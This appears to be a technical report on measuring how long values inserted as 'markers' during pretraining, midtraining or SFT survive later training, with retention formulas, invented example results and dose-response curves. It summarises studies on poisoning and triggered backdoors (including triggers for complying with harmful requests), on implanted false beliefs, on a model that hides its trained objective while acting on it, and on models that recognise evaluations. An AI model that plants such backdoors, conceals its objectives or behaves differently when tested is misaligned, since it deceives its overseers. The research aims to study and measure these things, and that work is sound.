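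Another kind of watermark replaces ordinary letters with lookalike characters. When several document owners used it, each with a different secret pattern, the watermarks weakened one another because the model learned most of the possible spellings. Random strings had little effect on each other because there are so many possible strings. Markers in one run should come from unrelated settings, because three preferences about harbours, for example, might interfere with one another in the same way.

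Bordt and Pawelczyk's watermarks were random noise added at regular intervals to the numbers that represent the input tokens. At a 1% false alarm rate, later watermarks were easier to detect than earlier ones. Each watermark was noise of the same strength, so content cannot explain the difference. Results from the Hubble models are consistent with this. Texts inserted only in the first quarter of pretraining were not memorised by the end, while texts inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more than texts spread throughout. That comparison required a separate model for each period.

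Some watermarks resemble values more closely. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) uses documents about an invented dish, Heritage Pie, with four made-up attributes. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, in *Radioactive Secrets*, taught models secret responses to secret prompts by altering less than 0.005% of the data, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training text. A fixed response to a fixed prompt is still much narrower than a disposition.

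A value marker would measure whether early training still affects the model's choices in new situations. Post-training is unlikely to change how a model handles a random string, but it constantly changes how the model chooses. A string could therefore outlast a value inserted at the same time, and a developer who relied on strings alone would overestimate how long values last. Strings are easy to insert alongside the value markers, in separate neutral documents. If the string from midtraining remains detectable while the preference inserted with it fades, the developer knows that later training did not erase everything from that stage.

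### Three markers at three stages

An experiment with facts offers a precedent for using one marker per stage. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions and answers, one after another. The sets differed only in the people they concerned, whose names the researchers had replaced with random ones. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could distinguish names in the first set from names in the sixth with over 90% accuracy. After the model had trained for 30 more passes through all the data mixed together, the accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training again on one set sometimes shifted the activations for other sets, so material from different stages does not stay fully separate.

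For a study of values, suppose the developer keeps the harbour preference and adds two markers from unrelated invented settings. One is a preference between equally good dyes made from bark and from root, and the other is between round and flat seeds with equal yields. Each marker has its own fictional assistant, so that the three do not become traits of one character. The developer inserts one marker in late pretraining, one in midtraining and one in SFT, using plain documents each time. If the SFT marker were inserted as conversations instead, a difference between stages could be due to format.

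With hundreds of markers, the developer could assign each to a stage at random and let differences in content average out. Wei, Godbole and colleagues did something similar when they randomly chose how often each text would appear. With three markers in one run, random assignment cannot separate the effect of the stage from that of the content. The developer therefore rotates the markers so that each appears once at every stage:

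| Assignment | Late pretraining | Midtraining | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harbour | Dye | Seed |
| 2 | Dye | Seed | Harbour |
| 3 | Seed | Harbour | Dye |

Another set of three assignments, with the markers in the reverse order, would meet the same condition, so the developer chooses between the two sets at random.

Each assignment needs four models because every marker has two opposite versions, which the developer has to combine evenly. The percentages below are invented.

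| Model | Harbour marker | Dye marker | Seed marker | Chooses northern harbour after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | Bark | Round | 72% |
| 2 | North | Root | Flat | 66% |
| 3 | South | Bark | Flat | 44% |
| 4 | South | Root | Round | 38% |

The two north models average 69% and the two south models average 41%, so the harbour marker still makes a difference of 28 points. The dye marker has also affected the choice of harbour, since the bark models average 58% and the root models 52%. The same comparison for the seed marker gives a difference of zero. The dye marker's effect does not distort the 28 points because each side of the harbour comparison contains one bark model and one root model. If the developer had trained only models 1 and 4, the difference would have been 34 points, and the developer could not have known that 6 of them came from the dye marker.

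The four models provide a table of interactions like Bordt and Pawelczyk's, but for the real run, and the measurements can be repeated after every stage of post-training. With 1,000 test cases per model, sampling of the cases gives each difference a standard error of about 1.5 points. Any variation between training runs adds to this error.

These comparisons would still miss an effect that does not depend on the version of the other markers. For example, the dye documents might weaken the harbour preference equally whether they favour bark or root. To check for this, the developer trains two models with only the harbour marker, one for each version. The marker is inserted in midtraining, and the other two stages use neutral documents. The difference between these two models should match the difference from the third assignment. This check resembles the sotagliflozin researchers' second group.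 Two control arms receive neutral documents at all three stages, with the data in a different order in each. They reveal side effects common to all the markers and give a rough idea of how much training runs vary.

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Three assignments with four models each | 12 |
| Harbour marker alone, in both versions | 2 |
| Control arms | 2 |
| Total | 16 |

Testing each marker separately at each stage, with two models per version, would take 36 runs, or 38 with the control arms. All 16 runs can start from the same checkpoint in late pretraining, so the developer pays for most of pretraining only once, or not at all if a suitable checkpoint is public.

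Before starting the 16 runs, the developer can run the dependence test on the three sets of marker documents and a neutral set. Adding a brief round of SFT after each short run, and measuring the outcomes before and after SFT, would give early warning of links like the one between owls and acacias. If two markers interact strongly, replacing one at that point takes a few hundred training steps instead of 16 runs.

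## Scoring words, actions and stored knowledge

The 16 runs produce a great many percentages, and the developer still has to turn them into a statement about how much of each marker survived. Write *m* for the rate at which the marked model shows the marker and *c* for the control arm's rate, with the subscript 0 for just after insertion and *t* for after a later stage. Retention, as in the earlier examples, is then

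retention = (*m*ₜ − *c*ₜ) / (*m*₀ − *c*₀)

When retention is 0, the test no longer distinguishes the two models.

### Why the control arm needs a second reading

Baines and colleagues published enough detail to calculate retention for their trading charter. They compared a 110-billion-parameter model midtrained on charter documents with a control midtrained on unrelated text. After general instruction training, they measured how often each model picked the crew the charter required when another crew would have been more profitable. They measured again after several kinds of training on the task itself. Taking the reading before task training as the starting point gives these figures:

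| Examples in the task training | Charter model follows charter | Control follows charter | Lead | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 16% | 17 points | 1.00 |
| Charter and profit always agree | 90% | 37% | 53 points | 3.12 |
| The same, but 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 8 points | 0.47 |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 0 points | 0.00 |

When 2% of the examples favoured profit, training left the charter model at 13% and lowered the control from 16% to 5%, so almost half of the charter model's lead remained. A developer who had measured the control only before this training would compare 13% with 16% and wrongly conclude that nothing of the marker was left.

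Retention can also exceed 1, unlike that of a physiological tracer, whose labelled atoms do not multiply. The model's lead tripled after training on examples in which the charter and profit agreed, apparently because they taught it to act on what it had read.

Retention is zero in the last row because of a ceiling effect, since at 98% neither model had room to outscore the other. On two charter rules that the task training did not cover, the charter model still scored 53%, compared with 19% for the control.

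The starting lead of 17 points is doubtful because much of it came from the charter model giving usable answers more often. Before the task training, the scoring program could not parse 26% of the charter model's answers and 57% of the control's. Among answers that named either the charter's crew or the most profitable one, both models chose the charter's crew about 70% of the time. Retention is divided by the starting lead, so it means little when that lead is close to zero or depends on how the developer counts unusable answers. The developer should choose the counting rule in advance and report the share of unusable answers for each arm at every stage.

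### Words, choices and recall

The formula works for any score, but a marker's retention can differ across the model's statements about itself, its choices and its recall.

Asking the model what it values is the quickest test, but its answer may not match its behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that training could almost eliminate a model's admissions of its trained objective while the model kept acting on it. The charter model that endorsed the charter but made choices favouring profit shows the opposite mismatch.

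A model's self-descriptions can also change from one answer to the next. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, repeatedly asked a model trained to write insecure code whether it differed from a standard assistant. In one answer it mentioned that it could generate malware, and in another it claimed to be designed for writing romance. A developer who asks only once may therefore record an answer the model doesn't usually give.

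Choices are better evidence, but only if the marker and a rival motive favour different answers. If the northern harbour is also the cheaper one, choosing it doesn't show whether the model followed the marker or the price. Baines and colleagues made the charter's rules independent of price, so that a program could generate cases where the two agreed or conflicted. Their first version lacked this independence because the charter sometimes left several crews eligible, and the models then defaulted to the cheapest.

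Success at a task can be just as misleading. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about a fictional "Python 4" programming language. The models then solved more coding problems, including ones whose reference solutions used rules that the later fine-tuning had left out. They solved these with workarounds that avoided the rules, so their success did not show that they had adopted the rules. The scoring program therefore has to check for the marked choice itself.

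In the harbour study, the two options are equally good, so nothing else favours either one. Such cases show whether a preference exists but not how strong it is. To measure strength, the developer can make the southern harbour 1%, 5% or 20% cheaper and find the discount at which the north arm switches. This can also distinguish between two models that choose north every time at equal prices, because they may switch at different discounts. Baines and colleagues varied the crews' prices in this way. After training on ambiguous examples, the charter model's choices hardly depended on price, but after training with 2% conflicting examples, they depended on it strongly.

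Recall tests measure part of what this report calls storage. Baines and colleagues wrote 14 multiple-choice questions on each of the charter's seven rules. They also counted how many rules a model mentioned when asked how it would pick a crew, and checked whether the rules affected its answers to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. The control arm should be given the same quiz because some correct answers are easy to guess, such as that a crew must be at least as skilled as the run is hard.

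A correct answer shows that the model still holds the information. After a wrong answer, a different question or a little retraining might still bring the information back, so recall sets only a lower limit on how much the model has stored. Recall also has to be distinguished from preference, because a model may remember that the fictional shipping assistant books northern harbours without favouring them itself.

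### How deeply a marker has taken hold

A marker that appears only in answers resembling the documents used to insert it would be a poor stand-in for a value. The developer can check for this before later training begins, using tests that Slocum and colleagues devised for false facts. They implanted 24 such facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot.

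Some tests examine whether the model applies the fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. Slocum and colleagues asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the belief held up when challenged, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

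Models trained on synthetic documents kept most of their implanted beliefs, except some of the most absurd. Models given the fact only in a prompt often abandoned it. Even a trained belief could depend on the question. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

The remaining tests use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, could do so for all but the most plausible falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may represent a statement differently without disbelieving it. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the stricter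 probe may have relied on that difference.

The application and pressure tests are easy to adapt to a preference. The developer can ask the model to write a booking program for grain ships and see which harbour the program tries first, or tell the model that its preference is an accident of training and see whether the preference persists. The probes are harder to adapt because a preference is neither true nor false, so they could test only a related fact, such as which harbour the fictional assistant books. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, so their success rates may not apply to values.

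### Traces in the activations

Inserted dispositions may also differ from naturally learned ones in ways that behaviour does not reveal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, including synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, the words often named the topic of the fine-tuning, such as "culinary" for a model trained on false baking facts.

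A language model that received these results and could send five prompts to each model identified the broad topic of training for 91% of the models. Without the results, it identified the topic for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. The fine-tuning documents all concern the same topic, so the model can predict them better by always favoring that topic. When they removed this bias from three models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

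Broad chat training left few traces or none, so a narrowly inserted marker probably differs from a value learned from varied data. The difference could affect how long the marker lasts, because later training on ordinary text would tend to remove a bias that makes such text harder to predict. If the marker depends on that bias, it will fade sooner than a naturally learned value.

However, the trace may reflect only the topic. A model trained on neutral documents about harbours would presumably lean towards shipping too. The north and south arms share a topic, so comparing their activations with each other would show whether the preference leaves its own trace.

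Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakens the traces. When ordinary text made up half the data, the language model could no longer identify the topic reliably, though one small Llama model also learned the false facts less well. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give some trait to study it.) Their models, trained to make biased medical decisions, had almost no activation traces even without chat data, and adding it made their written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's.

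These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Wang and colleagues added conversations to training on short answers, while Minder and colleagues added web text to training on documents. Wang and colleagues also found clear traces in some older models trained on synthetic documents. Mixing in ordinary text is therefore the better choice for a marker inserted through documents, and the control arm should get the same text. The developer should still measure the traces, since Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that what interpretability methods reveal depends strongly on the training method.

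### Errors that look like forgetting

Some tests, such as those with open questions, need a language model as the judge. Suppose the judge mislabels a share *e* of the answers that show the marker and the same share of those that don't. Every measured lead is then the true lead multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If *e* stays the same between stages, this factor cancels out of the retention formula. But SFT changes how a model writes, which may make its answers harder to judge. If *e* rises from 5% to 15%, the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and a marker that has not faded appears to have a retention of 0.78. The developer should therefore check the judge against human labels at every stage.

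Graham and colleagues tested their judge in four other ways, and it did well on all of them. They repeated its judgements with the answers in a different order, gave it artificial sets of answers with a known correct grouping, compared it with a smaller judge, and compared its groupings with those of a method that used no judge.

Damage to the model can also look like forgetting. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment (June 2026), reports that most of the model organisms tested had much less consistent preferences than the models they came from, even when their general knowledge was intact. Some also repeated their training material out of context. In one group trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% of 18,584 responses mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents.

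Commenters disputed how much damage this shows. One pointed out that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well, but conceded that the loss of consistent preferences might be real. Baines and colleagues found a similar loss in their own models after midtraining. It affected the control too, so the charter documents cannot be the only cause.

Inconsistent answers do not always mean that a model is incoherent. It may have read an ambiguous question in different ways, or have no preference. To exclude these explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions that had an obviously desirable answer or high stakes, and asked each one 20 times. A judge sorted the answers into incompatible positions. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in position *k*, then

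*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

measures their spread, and *e*^*H* (with *e* here the base of natural logarithms) gives the effective number of positions. A model that always takes the same position scores 1, and one that divides its answers evenly between two scores 2. Leading commercial models averaged about 1.06. The narrowly trained models had between 1.1 and 2.3 times as many positions, though two of them returned to normal when the researchers mixed harmless data into their training.

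The harbour questions cannot reveal incoherence because a coherent model may also have no preference between equal harbours. The developer therefore also needs some easy questions, where, for example, only one harbour is deep enough for the ship. If a model answers a share *r* of all questions at random, its accuracy on the easy ones falls to 1 − *r*/2, so an accuracy of 90% implies that *r* is 20%. When the control is at 50%, random answers also multiply the marked model's lead by 1 − *r*, so with *r* at 20% an unchanged preference would show a retention of 0.8. If the north arm picks the northern harbour on easy questions even when it is too shallow, it has learned to repeat an answer rather than apply a preference.

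A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and it can recognise one from superficial features. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to output a signal that stands for recognising an evaluation. On one benchmark, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the signal almost perfectly. If post-training makes a model more cautious in anything resembling a quiz, the marker will seem to fade even though its effect on ordinary work is unchanged. The developer can reduce this risk by presenting the same choice in many forms. Baines and colleagues used 100 templates, including memos, letters, tables and telegrams, and kept ten out of training for the tests.

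### How many questions and how many training runs

Suppose the developer wants to tell a marked model that chooses north 60% of the time from a control that does so 50% of the time. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 0.84 and 1.96. The number of questions for each arm is

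*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

Telling 55% from 50% would take about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 20 questions 20 times each gives less information than asking 400 different questions once each, because answers to the same question tend to agree. Baines and colleagues note a similar problem in their data, where a single response could contain two decisions.

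Retention is the ratio of two leads, so it is less certain than either. If the errors in the two leads are independent, their squared relative errors add. In the invented results for the north and south arms, the lead fell from 56 points to 36, each with a standard error of about 2 points. Retention is therefore 0.64, with a relative error of √((2/56)² + (2/36)²), or about 6.6%, and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.73.

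That interval does not include the variation between training runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine random details such as the order of the data. Asking one model more questions cannot show how large that variation is.

The results of Baines and colleagues suggest that the variation can be large. Four controls built from the same 27-billion-parameter model had read different amounts of unrelated text. After identical training on ambiguous examples, they followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, in order of increasing text. The standard deviation of these rates is about 8 points, while sampling error, with 3,000 decisions per model, is only about one point. The rates also show no steady trend with the amount of text, so most of the spread probably comes from chance differences between runs.

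If runs vary that much, a comparison between one marked model and one control has a standard error of about 12 points with 385 questions each. With 10,000 questions each, the standard error is still about 11 points. Five runs per arm, each with 385 new questions, reduce it to about 5 points with fewer than a fifth as many questions. Detecting a difference of 10 points with 80% power would take about a dozen runs per arm. Training the marked and control models in pairs with the same data order might reduce that number, but the developer would have to measure by how much.

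With variation this large, differences in the 16-run study would have a standard error of about 8 points, because the study compares two models with two others for each marker and stage. The harbour marker's 28-point difference would still stand out, but the dye marker's apparent 6-point effect on the choice of harbour could easily be chance, however many questions the developer asked.

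## Setting the dose and the point of insertion

Inserting more marker data makes a difference easier to detect. But a large dose can disturb the model's other behaviour, as Hu and colleagues found, or push the marker's score so close to its maximum that later declines barely show.

### A pilot dose-response curve

A pilot study can find a suitable dose. The developer trains several pairs of north and south arms from the same checkpoint, giving each pair more harbour documents than the last, and measures the difference between the two arms in each pair just after insertion. Each run also needs a test of an unrelated skill, such as coding. The results below are invented.

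| Marker tokens per arm | Difference between north and south arms | Change in coding score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 2 points | 0 |
| 1 million | 10 points | 0 |
| 3 million | 32 points | 0 |
| 10 million | 55 points | −1 |
| 30 million | 62 points | −4 |
| 100 million | 64 points | −9 |

The differences follow the Hill equation, which pharmacologists use to relate the dose of a drug to its effect:

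difference = 64 × *x*^1.5 / (*x*^1.5 + 3^1.5)

Here *x* is the dose in millions of tokens, 64 points is the largest difference the documents can produce, and 3 million tokens is the dose that produces half that difference. The exponent, 1.5, sets how steeply the curve rises.

The largest doses would hide forgetting. Suppose later training weakens the marker as much as cutting the original dose by two-thirds would have. With an original dose of 30 million tokens, the difference would fall from 62 points to 55, a retention of 0.89. With 3 million tokens, it would fall from 32 points to 10, a retention of 0.31. The marker weakens equally in both cases, so retention figures are comparable only between markers that start with similar differences.

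With a dose slightly above the middle of the rising part, the marker can weaken and still be detected. With 5 million tokens, the difference would start at about 44 points, and the same loss would leave about 19, still many times the sampling error of 2 points. If training runs vary as much as Baines and colleagues' controls did, any one row of the table could be 10 points off, so the developer should fit a curve to all the doses instead of relying on a single row.

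The pilot should use a model the same size as the one in the main study. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the data or less, and its recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training did not help. At 20%, the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none.

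Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Until biographies are common enough, using that capacity for web text reduces the model's overall error more than using it for biographies. Larger models have a lower threshold, so a pilot on a small model could show no effect at a dose that works well in a large one.

### Tokens, documents and shares

Those results suggest measuring the dose as a share of the training data, but experiments on inserted behaviour suggest measuring the absolute amount. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were meant to change the model's behaviour. They tested four changes separately. Three used a trigger phrase that was supposed to make the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful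 requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour one product over another or give a wrong answer to a factual comparison.

Three of the four changes were still measurable after SFT and DPO. The fourth, compliance with harmful requests, was not, but the models had not reliably learned it even before post-training, so its absence is not evidence of overwriting.

Of the four, the product preference is closest to a marker value, because Zhang and colleagues chose the favoured product at random and the preference needed no trigger. But they tested it with new questions about the same products, so they measured something narrower than a disposition. They also wrote the inserted documents as conversations, which may have helped the preference carry over into chat.

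They then reduced the dose for the gibberish behaviour tenfold at a time. The behaviour clearly persisted at 0.001% of the data but not at 0.0001%. Because every model trained on the same amount of text, the experiment could not show whether the dose's share of the data or its absolute amount mattered.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two by giving larger models more ordinary text and the same number of inserted documents. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to produce a similar gibberish behaviour, and 100 were not. At an average of 1,680 tokens per document, the two studies fit together as follows:

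| Inserted tokens | Share of pretraining data | Study | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 million | 0.0001% | Zhang and colleagues | Not clearly |
| 0.17 million | 0.0014% | Souly and colleagues, 600-million-parameter model | No |
| 0.42 million | 0.00016% | Souly and colleagues, 13-billion-parameter model | Yes |
| 0.42 million | 0.0035% | Souly and colleagues, 600-million-parameter model | Yes |
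| 1.00 million | 0.001% | Zhang and colleagues | Yes |

Every dose that worked had more tokens than every dose that failed. Share of the training data did not separate them, however, since a dose of 0.0014% failed while one almost nine times smaller worked. This comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training and Souly and colleagues did not. Still, Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples was what mattered most during fine-tuning, even when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

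The conflict with the biographies probably comes from what the models had to learn. Gu and colleagues inserted 320,000 biographies with five details each, and these details compete for a small model's capacity. A behaviour such as writing gibberish after a trigger uses very little of that capacity. A marker value resembles such a behaviour as long as its documents repeat the same preference and do not add hundreds of facts about the invented coast.

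The dose also depends on how many times each document is repeated. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times and found that the gain in the log-probability of the exact text grew in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token after one exposure to 0.726 after 32. The rate at which a model chooses the northern harbour cannot keep growing in proportion, because it cannot exceed 100%. A token count also doesn't show whether the model saw 5,000 documents once or 500 documents ten times, though the second set gives it far less variety from which to learn a general preference.

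Even the count and the share together may not define the dose. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model wrote for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were written under the German instruction, and was zero when all of them were.

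The proposed explanation is that the added lists let the student link German to the name instead of to number lists in general. Removing the name from the training prompts eliminated the effect. A model trained on marker documents could similarly link the preference to a fictional assistant's name if similar documents without the preference never mention that name. The developer should therefore keep the rest of the mix the same at every dose, and report its contents and the numbers of tokens, distinct documents and repetitions.

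### Spacing and novelty

In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of how long inserted material lasts. They wrote five absurd paragraphs, including one in which clouds are sheep grazing in the sky, and generated about 200 rewordings of each. They inserted one paragraph at a time into the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Google model and tracked how well the model predicted the paragraph's four to six oddest words.

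After 10, 50 or 200 presentations in a row, the model forgot quickly at first, but forgetting then levelled off, and it could still predict some of the words after 10,000 further steps. Most of these runs used only two examples per step, so 10,000 steps covered about 20,000 examples. The plateau may not hold over a full post-training run.

Spaced presentations also left a lasting memory, which persisted for another 10,000 steps after the researchers had spread 200 rewordings over 5,000 steps. One presentation every 1,200 steps was enough for the model to predict the words perfectly, because the effect of each presentation carried over to the next. These results show that both schedules work, but not whether one leaves a longer-lasting memory than the other.

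Later work gives a reason to avoid packing marker documents together. Souly and colleagues resumed training an open 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied how many inserted examples shared a batch, the group of examples used for one weight update. When more inserted examples shared a batch, it took more of them in total to produce the same behaviour, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates. The arrangement also affected how fast the behaviour faded during further training on clean data. But the researchers compared only three arrangements, and the fading curves for two of them crossed, so they drew no general rule.

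A sensible compromise is to put a few documents containing the marker in each batch over a short window. Spreading them over a whole training stage would leave no clear starting point for measuring the marker's half-life.

Novelty also affected retention. Sun and colleagues compared each absurd paragraph with a sensible one that used the same odd words, and with a scrambled version. The model remembered the absurd paragraphs longest, which suggests that material lasts best when it is surprising but still coherent, though five paragraphs are a small basis for that conclusion.

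The follow-up, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025), used 1,320 texts and measured how far their content spread rather than how long it lasted. For example, after learning a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also described polluted water as vermilion. Such spread was common when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before learning the text, and rare when the probability was higher. Presenting a text three times, 20 steps apart, was enough to produce this pattern.

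The surprise that may make a marker durable could therefore also make it less orthogonal. A developer can check this before training by measuring the probability the unmarked model assigns to the key words in the marker documents. In the follow-up, rewriting texts so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word cut the spread by a median of 75% in one family of models and 50% in two others, and the models still learned the texts. In marker documents, such additions should describe the setting without giving reasons for the preference.

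### A maintenance dose

Bordt and Pawelczyk used one of the experiments in their shared training run to build a language model counterpart to maintenance dosing, in which a doctor follows a first dose of a drug with smaller doses that replace what the body eliminates. They took four texts about invented entities, generated 10,000 paraphrases of each, and wrote four questions per text to test whether the model had learned the content.

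Every 1,000 training steps, a control program measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answers and compared it with a target, which rose linearly from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end. The program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next 1,000 steps if the measured value was more than 5% below the target, and halved it if the value was more than 5% above. This caused sudden spikes in the amount of inserted text, so Bordt and Pawelczyk later capped the size of each change.

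The final probability was 0.05, short of the target, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The program had inserted 26 million tokens, or 0.012% of the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk consider this a success because a model that has not seen the texts is very unlikely to answer such specific questions correctly. But the measured value was noisy throughout, and the amount inserted per 1,000 steps varied from about 0.1 to 0.8 million tokens.

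With a constant target, a controller could also measure forgetting. Within a single stage, it would create the plateau that ordinary training lacks. Suppose 1,000 steps of other training remove a fraction *k* of the marker's lead *L*, and each inserted document adds *g* points. Holding the lead steady then takes

*n* = *kL* / *g*

documents per 1,000 steps. If *k* is 0.1, *L* is 40 points and *g* is 0.01, *n* is 400. Conversely, a developer who knows *g* from the pilot and records *n* can calculate *k*. Bordt and Pawelczyk's rising target does not allow this calculation, because some of the inserted text went towards raising the level and some towards replacing what the model forgot.

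A controller is less suitable for the main comparison. Running one separately in each arm would give the north and south arms different doses and hide any forgetting while it ran. The developer can instead run the controller in the pilot, record how many documents it inserts at each point, and use that fixed schedule for both arms.

### Choosing the stage

The point of insertion affects how strongly the model learns a marker at first and how much training follows that could overwrite it. These effects can cancel out. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents throughout a midtraining stage of 23,852 updates, during which the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates had an average peak effect of 0.084 nats per token, and 21% of it remained at the end of the stage. Documents inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.022, but 82% of that remained.

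Both groups therefore ended at about 0.018. A developer who measured only the final model would conclude that timing made no difference and that the model had forgotten little. The measured peaks are also underestimates, because the first measurement came on average 495 updates after insertion.

Inserting the marker during pretraining is the most realistic test of whether a value learned early can last. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two earlier studies as evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining is hard to remove in post-training. But the marker also has to survive the rest of pretraining, and the Hubble models had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter. Inserting the marker late in pretraining avoids most of that loss and takes much less compute to repeat.

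A marker inserted during SFT goes through fewer later training stages, and because the SFT stage is small, a modest number of documents makes up a large share of its data. The unit used to measure the dose can therefore reverse a comparison between stages. Suppose 5 million marker tokens in a 5-billion-token midtraining stage produce a lead of 40 points, and 2 million in a 100-million-token SFT stage produce a lead of 20. SFT is then more effective per million marker tokens (10 points versus 8), but midtraining is more effective per 0.1% of the stage's data (40 points versus 1).

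Comparing equal doses can't show which stage is better, whatever unit they are measured in, so the developer should match effects instead. A pilot at each stage can identify the dose that gives a lead of about 44 points, so that the markers start from the same place on the dose-response curve. Because early markers go through more training, the developer can also compare how much of each marker's lead survives a stage they all share, such as DPO.

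For a first study with a single insertion point, midtraining is the best choice. It normally uses documents, all of post-training comes after it, and developers who try to teach values early, as Li and colleagues did, often do it at this stage.

### Branching from a public checkpoint

A developer could put a marker in a model it intends to release. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers include harmless, controlled backdoors at several rates in large pretraining runs and check what remains at the end. This would test retention at full scale and under real post-training, which small experiments can only approximate.

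The drawback is that a released model's outputs enter the training data of later models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes two routes. Companies train new models on answers and reasoning written by older ones, and people publish text online about how existing models behave. Filtering may not close the first route, because subliminal learning can pass a preference from one model to another through lists of numbers alone. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports this for a preference for dogs. A marked model's outputs might therefore still pass on its preference for harbours after every mention of harbours has been deleted.

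The danger to users is small. Forethought expects that developers can usually override narrow, easily noticed behaviours with new training data, and subliminal learning generally requires the two models to share a starting point. But an inherited preference would distort later measurements. If the next model already prefers north, its control arm will too, and the developer cannot tell an inserted preference from an inherited one.

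Branching avoids this. The developer copies a checkpoint from before midtraining, inserts the marker in the copy, and trains that copy through the later stages without releasing it. Olmo 3 suits this because it is fully public, and Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for running such experiments on it and its predecessor.

Banaei and colleagues reduced the training they had to do by starting from a public checkpoint, the one at which midtraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 began. It included the saved state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. They used the developer's own published run as the control twin for midtraining, so they had to train only one new model at that stage. The developer had also published runs with the data in other orders, so the team could measure chance variation without training more models.

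In a marker study, the published run would be a useful additional control, but it could not replace one trained on neutral documents, because its training data contains nothing about the invented harbours. Public checkpoints also tend to be smaller than the models companies sell, and the threshold that Gu and colleagues found suggests that a dose may not have the same effect in a larger model. A company can branch from one of its own unreleased checkpoints in the same way.

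Whichever checkpoint the developer uses, they should keep the marker documents and the marked model's answers off the open web, or invent new names for each study. Otherwise a web crawler could carry the reused names into the pretraining data of the next checkpoint.

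## Measuring how fast a marker fades

Retention at the end of a stage shows how much of a marker is left, but not whether it is still fading. If retention is 0.5 after SFT, the marker may be declining steadily towards zero, or it may have lost half its strength in the first few hundred examples and barely changed since. The difference matters to a developer who plans to double the amount of SFT. A half-life summarizes the speed of the decline in one number, but it stays constant only if the marker fades exponentially.

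### The exponential law

A drug has a constant half-life if the body removes the same fraction of what remains in every hour. For a marker, let *R* be retention, *t* the amount of later training, and *k* the rate of loss per unit of training. Then

d*R*/d*t* = −*kR*

and, since *R* starts at 1,

*R* = *e*^(−*kt*)

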